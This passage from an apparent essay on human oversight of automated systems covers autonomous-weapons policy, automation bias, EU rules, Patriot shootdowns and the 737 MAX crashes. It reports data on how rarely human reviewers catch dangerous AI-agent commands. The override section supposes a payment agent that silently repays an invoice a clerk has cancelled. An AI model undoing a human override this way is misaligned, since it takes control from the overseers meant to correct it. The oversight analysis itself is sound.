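The 2023 wording may soon be out of date, if it is not already, because in mid-2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee also approved a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft makes "appropriate levels" more specific by adding requirements that an engineer could test. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop its actions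 and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets.

### The argument over a treaty

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that lets them add protocols on particular weapons. According to the legal news site Jurist, most governments at the talks hold that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. On this view, new rules should state what a commander must know and control when a weapon will choose its target later. Supporters want those rules in place before the weapons become too common to regulate easily.

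Russia replies that existing law already governs autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms. It has also argued in earlier rounds that autonomy can make attacks more precise and spare civilians. If so, a broad ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

The Russian reply is a weak objection to a treaty. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 even though general rules against unnecessary suffering already existed, and the specific ban removed room for argument. Verification is a more serious problem. A software update could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one, and an inspector would see no difference. States that expect their rivals to cheat have little reason to give up an advantage. Rules on training, records and areas of use would still at least bind the armed forces that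 intend to obey them.

On 29 October 2026 a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for the CCW to begin negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. But the CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

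Its Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had asked for twenty-five days of negotiations in 2027, leading to a draft protocol that year. Early on 21 November, the conference instead gave a group of government experts a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028. States will wait until it is drafted to decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

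The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome of the Geneva talks a significant step forward, while campaigners complained that it was the lowest common denominator (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "glass half full or half empty" (ABC News, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

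The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states on the side of binding rules. Its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (2026), slightly overstates the result, because according to Jurist the count includes states that are only open to negotiating such an instrument. The count is still a better guide to support for a binding treaty than the 163 votes in October, because that resolution did not specify the instrument's legal force.

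Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as other states did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. That would avoid the veto, but the military powers whose weapons worry them most would probably stay out. In the meantime, armed forces have to work from existing law and their own policies.

### What Petrov's decision proves

Nuclear launch is the extreme case of a severe and irreversible decision, and the people making it may have only minutes. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when a satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, and he was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered it.

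Petrov later explained his reasoning to the *Washington Post*. He had learned to expect a massive first strike, and five missiles made no sense as a way to start a war. He also did not fully trust the new satellite system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches, but he was still far from certain.

The Petrov incident shows that a person can catch a machine's error by using knowledge the machine lacks. Petrov could consider whether the attack was plausible, which the satellites could not do because they only detected light. This is a good reason to have someone with an independent source of evidence between a sensor and a decision.

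Petrov's case does not prove that a person will usually make the right call. He had technical training that he thought his fellow officers lacked, and a different officer might have reported the warning as genuine. Three weeks earlier, with people making every decision, Soviet commanders and a fighter pilot had shot down a Korean airliner that strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people.

Petrov also had no power to launch anything. He reported to people who would advise the leadership, and nobody knows what they would have done with a different report. A rule that protects only the launch decision would therefore allow a government to automate his post, leaving a president to decide based on an alarm that nobody had questioned. The Senate committee's draft would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it does not ban using AI for nuclear targeting.

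The argument for keeping a person in the nuclear launch decision therefore depends more on the unequal consequences of the possible mistakes than on human reliability. A country that can still retaliate after absorbing an attack loses comparatively little by waiting for a person to decide, while launching on a false alarm could start a nuclear war. The argument is weaker for a country that expects to lose its weapons in a first strike, so protecting those weapons also gives people more time to decide.

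Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China appeared to go further after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

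US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. "Involved" is also a weak requirement, since the finance manager who set the £50,000 limit was involved in the fraudulent payment. Without a text, neither government can hold the other to a particular form of control, such as a person approving each strike.

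### Supplier or user

An army that buys its software also has to settle who chooses which decisions need a person. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

The Pentagon wanted access for "all lawful purposes" and held that a private company should not define them, according to Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026). The democratic argument for this position is that voters can remove a government and courts can restrain it, but voters cannot remove a supplier's management. Commanders also need to know that a system will work during an operation, whatever its maker thinks of the mission.

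Anthropic held that it should refuse certain very harmful uses even if that meant losing the contract. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The reliability argument is easier to defend than a general moral veto, because a developer often knows about faults that a buyer has not found. Requiring only that a use be lawful is also a low standard if the law leaves the human role as open as Directive 3000.09 does.

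White House policy favours the user over the supplier. The 2026 memorandum bars suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a fielded government AI system without prior federal approval. It also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that this requirement is widely seen as a response to the Anthropic dispute. The military chain of command is accountable for the use of AI. A supplier can still decline to sell, but it has little room to set conditions on how its system is used.

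In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

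These rulings concern the government's treatment of a supplier, so they do not settle how much human judgment a weapon needs. They do suggest that a supplier should raise the matter before the sale. A developer that knows its model is unsafe without human approval should tell the buyer then and share the test results, and the contract should name who may later relax that requirement. The same applies to the developer of a payment agent, who knows better than the wholesaler how likely the agent is to accept a forged invoice.

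### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automatically refusing an online loan or job application would normally count, while recommending a film would not.

The article contains large exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and provides safeguards. Where it relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their side and contest the result. The law therefore often allows a machine to decide first and brings in a human only when someone objects. That suits a loan refusal, which a bank can reverse,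 better than it would suit anything irreversible. (In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make the permitted cases clearer, so organisations should check the text in force.)

European data protection authorities state in their guidance that a decision is still "solely" automated if an employee merely clicks "confirm". For the review to count as human involvement, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data.

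Cases are harder when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a score predicting how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and the bank refused the loan. When the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score, it described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

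In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a person's credit score is an automated decision if a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost every case where the applicant had a poor score. The judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, applicants would have rights against the bank, which could not explain the score, but no rights under Article 22 of the GDPR against the credit agency that calculated it and could explain it.

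Under the ruling, a score's practical influence matters more than the job title of whoever acts on it. A lender can measure that influence by counting how often loan officers approve applicants who fall below its threshold. If they approve only four out of 1,000, the score is very probably determining the outcome, even if the lender's procedures require human review. A higher number would not be enough to show that officers are using their judgment, because they might be departing from the score at random. The lender should also check whether they depart from it for good reasons, such as a new job that the credit file does not yet show. An officer who sees only the name, the amount and the score cannot know of such reasons.

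## Equipping a supervisor to notice and act in time

Choosing which decisions need a person achieves little unless that person can notice an error and act before it does harm. A loan officer with the full credit file can still miss a mistake if she has two minutes per applicant and the system's scores have looked right all week. Psychologists studied this problem in control rooms and cockpits long before there were AI agents to supervise, and most of their findings are discouraging.

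### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. This usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over is harder than the old manual job because something has already gone wrong and the operator now has less practice.

Skill and knowledge fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a chemical process to a new level smoothly in a few moves, but someone out of practice overshoots and corrects, and then cannot tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections. A person who has only been watching also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Manual operators used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding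 to an alarm doesn't have that time.

Sustained monitoring is nearly impossible for people. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to judge which of those decisions to reject.

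Bainbridge also reported a worry that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned through manual work, which later operators would never acquire. The wholesaler's clerk might find a sudden change of bank details odd because she paid suppliers herself for years, but a successor hired to watch the agent may lack that instinct.

### What people miss and what they obey

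Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, or to miss a problem the machine doesn't flag even when other evidence reveals it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that it can erode a user's ability to control an AI system. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both forms in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999).

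Eighty students used a basic flight simulator, steering with a joystick while they watched four gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong advice on another six.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students who had only the instruments missed 3% of them. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though a correct instrument was on the same screen.

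Despite those figures, the students who had the aid did better overall. They responded correctly to about 89 events in 100, against 84 for the others, according to *Automation*, Skitka's fuller account for NASA. They got about eleven more events right where the aid worked and about six fewer where it failed. The aid is therefore worth having if every event matters equally, but very harmful if the events it misses are engine fires.

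The participants were students earning course credit, but professional pilots have made similar mistakes. Aviation Today also describes simulated flights in which a warning display falsely indicated an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators of fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

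People sometimes follow wrong advice even after checking it. Some see a reading that contradicts the advice and discount it, and others look at the reading without taking it in. A log entry that a team leader opened the toaster photograph is therefore weak evidence that she examined it.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found that people monitor automation badly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. The problem affects experts as well as beginners and teams as well as individuals, and neither simple practice nor instructions to be careful reliably fix it. A second experiment by Skitka tested three remedies with 48 people working alone and 48 pairs. Adding a second person made no difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each piece of advice. Teaching people about automation bias reduced how often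 they followed wrong advice from 3.84 times in six to 2.59, but they missed just as many events that the automation didn't announce.

AI agents that ask permission for each action produce a similar pattern. Developers approve 97% of permission requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, so the approval rate alone is little evidence of careless review. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a practice environment and swapped one request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

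An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it let through, so having them review the rest after the check would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

Anthropic was making the case for its own automated check, which it has since made the default for many users. The testers also had no project of their own at risk, and the decline within sessions may partly reflect who got that far, since people who click quickly reach fifty requests sooner. Still, developers' behavior on real projects gives little reason to expect much better, since a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

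The same developers reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but developers who reject plans this often are at least reading them.

A low catch rate can remove nearly all the value of a check. If the wholesaler's phone call about changed bank details gradually becomes a click that catches one fraud in twenty, the average saving falls from £80 to £5, little more than the cost of the clerk's time.

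### How long a person needs

A supervisor who does notice a problem still has to beat the clock. The time budget can be written as

detecting + understanding + deciding + acting + machine delay < T

where T is the time left until the last moment at which the intervention still works. That moment comes before the harm itself, sometimes well before.

Take a car driving itself at 100 km/h towards a lorry that has stopped 150 metres ahead, which the software has not recognised. Suppose the driver needs five seconds, divided like this:

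| Stage | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | The driver looks up and sees the lorry | 2.0 |
| Understanding | The driver realises that the car is not slowing down | 1.2 |
| Deciding | The driver chooses to brake | 0.6 |
| Acting | The driver's foot reaches the pedal and presses it | 0.8 |
| Machine delay | The brakes reach full force | 0.4 |

In five seconds the car covers about 139 metres. It has 11 metres left and needs about 48 to stop on a dry road, so it hits the lorry at close to 90 km/h. To stop in time, the driver would need to have the brakes fully on within 102 metres, or 3.7 seconds. At 50 km/h, the driver would have almost ten seconds.

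Whether five seconds is realistic depends on the driver. Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies of drivers taking back control from automation and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. But in many of these studies an alarm told drivers to take over, so they had to detect little for themselves. Some drivers are also much slower than the average. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 people took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when asked, with no emergency and no deadline. At 100 km/h, the slowest would have travelled more than 700 metres.

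Drivers also need time to regain full control after they take the wheel. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle down, a delay that Bainbridge's account of the out-of-practice operator would predict. A plan that relies on a fast human response therefore needs response times from the slow end of the range, measured in people who were doing what supervisors really do. The operator in Uber's fatal 2018 test drive, for example, had been looking at a phone. Boeing assumed that 737 MAX pilots would counter a control fault within about four seconds.

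When a supervisor needs more time to respond than T allows, urging them to be alert won't fix it. In the invoice case, detection alone took seven hours, while the bank transfer took seconds. The easy remedy is to increase T by holding payments to new accounts until someone is at work. Bainbridge argues that a process that cannot be slowed down and fails within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advises against building the process.

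### When errors are rare

Better systems make the supervisor's job harder in one respect, because the supervisor sees errors less often. Suppose a payment agent makes one serious error in 10,000 decisions and a supervisor reviews 200 decisions a day. An error will appear every 50 working days on average, or about five times a year. Because errors occur at random, there is a 14% chance that a new supervisor will see none in the first 100 working days, which is about five months.

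People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), asked volunteers to look for a target among overlapping objects, much as airport screeners do. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. The payment agent's errors are a hundred times rarer than the targets in the second case.

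False alarms then add pressure to let things through. If the supervisor wrongly queries just 1% of the correct decisions, that causes two needless delays a day, or about 100 for every real error. More than 99% of refusals will be mistaken, suppliers will complain, and the supervisor will reasonably conclude that the machine is usually right. Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance" for this sort of reason. The word suggests a failing in the person, which leads managers to consider training, but training does not address all the causes.

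When errors are rare, it is also hard for a manager to tell how well a supervisor catches them. If there are only five errors a year, an excellent supervisor and a poor one could both catch three by chance, and it would take years to tell them apart.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot missile crews faced several of these problems at once during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The Patriot's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the crew fired in what they believed was self-defence.

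The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, found that the crew were in the loop and had about a minute to decide. That was enough time to act, but they had few ways to check what the screen showed. They received no identification signal from the Tornado, probably because its equipment had failed. Their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no direct link to their headquarters. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it dealt more with generic threats than with recognising false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had held their fire, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it.

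On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Here too the system misidentified a friendly aircraft as a missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready without intending to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired once they were ready.

The crews' expectations were partly to blame. The designers had built the Patriot's procedures around heavy missile attacks, in which hesitation could be deadly. But a Defense Science Board task force (2005) counted only nine engagements of ballistic missiles, compared with some 41,000 sorties by coalition aircraft, so a track on the screen was far more likely to be a friendly aircraft than the training implied. Petrov could at least check his satellite warning against ground radar, while the crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute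 to decide and almost no information to help them.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed general law on equipping overseers, though it does not cover military systems. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. Developers must supply these systems in a way that lets people oversee them effectively while they are in use.

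The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to spot anomalies, be able to interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system in a safe state. For most systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

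In Skitka's experiment, adding a second person made no difference, but her pairs shared a screen and the second member had multiplication problems to do. Two people who examine the faces separately, without knowing each other's answer, have a better chance of catching an error, though her experiment did not test this.

None of this applies yet, because an amending regulation in summer 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start on 2 August that year. In the version on EUR-Lex, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product-safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The delay came partly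 because standards bodies missed two deadlines for writing the technical standards that companies would follow, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

The article asks developers to enable awareness of automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that a court would struggle to enforce a duty about what someone is aware of. Awareness also fixed only half the problem in Skitka's experiment. The bias depends on design and context too, including the conditions in which a deployer's staff work. A developer can put a warning about over-reliance on every screen, but it may not help if the deployer gives each reviewer 900 cases a day. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no limit on their workload.

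### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), arguing that the vast majority of the evidence shows people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors and biases, so the rules do not provide the protection they are supposed to. He argues that they also do harm, because they give officials a false sense of security about adopting a flawed system and let the people who sold and chose it avoid accountability.

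For example, a city might want to buy software that flags benefit claims as fraudulent, while critics object that it makes too many mistakes. The city could reply that a caseworker always makes the final decision, and buy the software. If the software then wrongly cuts off a family's income, the city can blame the caseworker, who had only four minutes and a red label to judge the claim by.

Green proposes requiring agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that the planned human oversight works in practice. Agencies would then have to submit that evidence to public review. Green does not conclude that governments should remove the caseworker.

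One reply is that people with an imperfect aid can still do better than people without one, as Skitka's students did overall, but that is a reason to buy the aid rather than a reason to have people oversee it. A stronger reply is that many of the worst results come from bad arrangements. It is unsurprising that people fail when they have to approve their sixtieth command in a row. Developers reject far more plans than commands, so the same people may do better under a different arrangement. Human review also has a value that error rates do not measure, because a claimant can tell a caseworker something that the designers never thought to ask.

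These replies narrow Green's claim without defeating it. They show that good oversight may be possible, but an agency must still prove that its own oversight is good. Green's criticism therefore applies most strongly to a rule that requires only that a person be in place. Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee a system "effectively". Regulators could read that as a demand for evidence, or they could accept a training certificate as sufficient. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how to check compliance.

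### What helps

**Workload limits** come first, because no other measure helps a reviewer who has no time. The shop can set a limit by timing a proper check. If it takes three minutes to study a customer's photograph and read the claim, a team leader who reviews for four hours a day can handle 80 claims. When 300 arrive, the shop can hire people, approve some types of claim by a fixed rule or let customers wait, but it should not let the pace rise. Fewer, larger decisions also help, so an agent might present one plan for a morning's work instead of sixty separate steps. Half an hour is a sensible first guess for the length of a review session, although that figure comes from experiments in which people watched a display, and reading varied cases may be less numbing.

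**Planted test errors** help when real errors are rare. If the wholesaler slips one false invoice a day into the clerk's 200, she meets an error daily instead of every ten weeks. After 50 days, her manager can judge her by 50 results instead of about one. The payment program must recognise the planted invoices and refuse to pay them, so that no money is lost if she misses one. Airports similarly add fake images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

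Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because the operator will stop trusting it. The wholesaler can avoid most of this loss of trust by telling the clerk that there will be tests, revealing each one as soon as she has made her decision, and leaving the planted errors out of the agent's record. A harder problem is that people can only plant errors they have thought of. Real incidents at other companies are a good source of ideas for new tests.

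**Practice** has to cover the task the supervisor will face when the system fails. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or a simulator where that is impractical. A simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but people need a realistic one to learn to react quickly and accurately. In an office, the clerk could process a batch of invoices each week without seeing the agent's answers, then compare. This maintains her knowledge of the suppliers, and the disagreements may expose faults in the agent. The most reliable systems may need the most training because they give people the least experience, but managers will be tempted to cut practice time when the agent is doing well.

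**Authority to refuse** means that a supervisor's refusal takes effect and that the supervisor isn't penalized for it if it was reasonable. Threatening people with blame is a poor substitute. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making airline pilots accountable for how they used automation had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable.

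Small details of the procedure can undo formal authority. If the clerk must write a paragraph to justify blocking a payment but can release one with a click, she will release more payments as the day goes on. The wholesaler could ask for one line whether she blocks or releases a payment. Since people can fill in a log without thinking, the line should record something she could only know by checking, such as the name of the person at the supplier who confirmed the new account.

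## Designing a manual override

A clerk who spots a false invoice and has the authority to refuse it still needs a control that blocks it. The designer of that control must decide whether the person's command or the machine's takes priority when the two conflict. Curran, Kennings and Shin (2024), in *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes*, warn that defaulting to either one can be catastrophic. The machine may be acting on a faulty sensor, or the person may be about to switch off the system that is keeping everyone safe.

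### Hard limits and soft limits

Airliners have long used both choices. On Airbus aircraft from the A320 onwards, computers relay the pilot's stick commands to the control surfaces and normally block any that would take the aircraft past set limits. Holding the stick fully to one side banks the aircraft to 67 degrees and no further. Pulling it fully back produces about as much lift as the wing can give without stalling. In a stall, the airflow breaks away from the wing and lift drops sharply.

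Boeing has traditionally given pilots final authority. On the 777, the control wheel gets harder to turn once the aircraft banks beyond about 35 degrees, but a pilot who applies enough force can bank further.

Hard limits help most when there is no time to think. A pilot who sees a hillside ahead can pull as hard as possible without judging how much load the wing can take. Soft limits help when something happens that the designers didn't anticipate. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific. The crew pulled out of the dive at around five times the force of gravity, roughly twice the aircraft's design limit. Everyone survived, but the aircraft landed with bent wings and parts of its tail missing. Defenders of Boeing's approach cite this case, although hard limits might have stopped the aircraft rolling over in the first place.

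Limits also depend on accurate data. In 2008, one unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false readings that the nose was far too high, and the flight computers twice pitched the aircraft down, injuring more than 100 people. The captain pulled back on the stick, at first with no apparent effect, and would have been better off without the limit. A year later, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The computers dropped the stall limit, as Airbus had designed them to do when speed data became unreliable. The crew needed that limit, because a pilot then held the nose up until the aircraft stalled and fell into the sea, killing 228 people.

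### Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose back down. MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor.

The pilots could stop or reverse an MCAS command at any time with thumb switches on the control wheel. But according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, MCAS would issue another nose-down command five seconds after the pilots released the switches if the sensor still showed a high angle.

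On 28 October 2018 an engineer fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. That night's crew fought repeated nose-down commands until the captain flipped two cutout switches, which disconnect the motor that moves the tail. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he turned the motor off again. The crew flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the tail with a hand-turned wheel.

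The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft with 189 people on board. The captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain countered it with his thumb switches while the first officer searched a handbook for the checklist on unreliable airspeed. They never reached the checklist that would have led them to the cutout switches.

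The captain then handed over the controls without mentioning how much correction the aircraft needed. In the last minute, MCAS applied about 23 seconds of nose-down movement, and the first officer countered with about ten seconds of nose-up. He also pulled on the column, at one point with 103 pounds of force, but could not prevent the crash, which killed everyone on board.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX failed shortly after take-off and read 59 degrees higher than the right one. The crew had more guidance than the Lion Air pilots, because the US regulator had issued an emergency instruction in November telling 737 MAX pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The crew used the switches after two MCAS commands. But they had not fully corrected the tail first, so the plane still tended to pitch down, and the switches had disconnected the pilots'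 electric control of the tail along with MCAS. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* explains that this left them with only the hand wheel to move the tail.

The wheel gets harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster, and the engines were still at take-off power. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, opposing the nose-down movement became harder and eventually impossible. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder logged two brief electric nose-up commands, which suggests that the crew had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

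### The pilots Boeing assumed

Boeing's estimate that pilots would react in four seconds conflicted with its own test data. CBS News reported that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Six internal reports recorded the finding, but Boeing did not pass it to the US regulator or to airlines. The pilots on both accident flights took about as long as the test pilot, first using their thumb switches 11 or 12 seconds after the first MCAS command began.

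The simulator tests behind the safety assessment were also too easy. The NTSB found that Boeing had reproduced the movement of the tail but not the failed sensor, so the test pilots had only the tail movement to deal with, while the accident crews also had a shaking column and conflicting readings.

Boeing had also removed an older override. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped any automatic nose-down movement of the tail. Boeing disabled this for MCAS because the system had to work while a pilot was pulling back. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), on a specialist aviation blog, argues that this change alone should have led Boeing to classify an MCAS malfunction as "hazardous" rather than "major". Boeing would then have used a second processor, already built into the flight computer, to check the first. It also criticises Boeing for assuming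 that a false command would move the tail by at most 0.6 units, which pilots could handle with the column alone. The first command on the Lion Air flight moved the tail 2.3 units.

How much the pilots contributed remains in dispute. The Indonesian investigators blamed a combination of design, maintenance and pilot errors (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). The NTSB (2023) complained that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to human performance. According to FlightGlobal, the board thought the Ethiopian crew could have kept the forces manageable by correcting the tail electrically, and that they failed to reduce thrust.

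That may well be right, but it is a poor defence of the override, because it means the cutout switches worked well only if pilots first corrected the tail and kept their speed down while the column shook and the instruments disagreed. Of the three crews that met much the same fault, only one landed. Boeing and the regulator had suggested that the aircraft's certification complied with the rules. The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by its Democratic staff, replies that two crashes of a compliant aircraft in under five months prove the rules inadequate.

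### What an override needs

The two crashes suggest five requirements. The wholesaler can apply each of them to its payment agent.

| The override must be | On the 737 MAX | For the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Boeing left MCAS out of the manuals and the training | The clerk has cancelled a practice payment herself |
| Reachable | The Lion Air crew never got to the right checklist | The cancel button sits beside the payment, not in a settings menu |
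| Quick | Pilots needed more than ten seconds, not four | The agent holds each payment for longer than a slow clerk needs |
| Strong enough | Neither the column nor the hand wheel could overcome the tail | Cancelling stops the bank transfer, not just the agent's next step |
| Not silently undone | MCAS began again after five seconds | The agent cannot resubmit a cancelled invoice |

The last requirement is easy to miss with software agents. An agent with instructions to clear the invoice queue may find the £48,000 invoice unpaid the next morning and pay it. The agent would be following its instructions correctly, just as MCAS was responding correctly to a sensor that still showed a high angle. The payment program therefore has to record the cancellation as a decision that only a person can reverse.

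An override should also disable as little as possible. On the previous generation of the 737, one of the two cutout switches disconnected only the automatic commands and left the pilots' electric control working. On the MAX, either switch disconnected both the automatic commands and the pilots' electric control. A payment system has the same flaw if a clerk can block a bad payment only by suspending her own access to the bank.

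Boeing's redesign addresses several of these faults. Boeing said MCAS would act only if both sensors agreed, would act only once in response to a false reading, and would never move the tail further than a pilot could counter with the column. Pilots would also get the missing information in their manuals and training.

### Three Mile Island

The override at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania would have met all five requirements, but using it destroyed the reactor. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water began to escape. About two minutes later, the emergency pumps started automatically and forced cold water into the reactor, as they should have.

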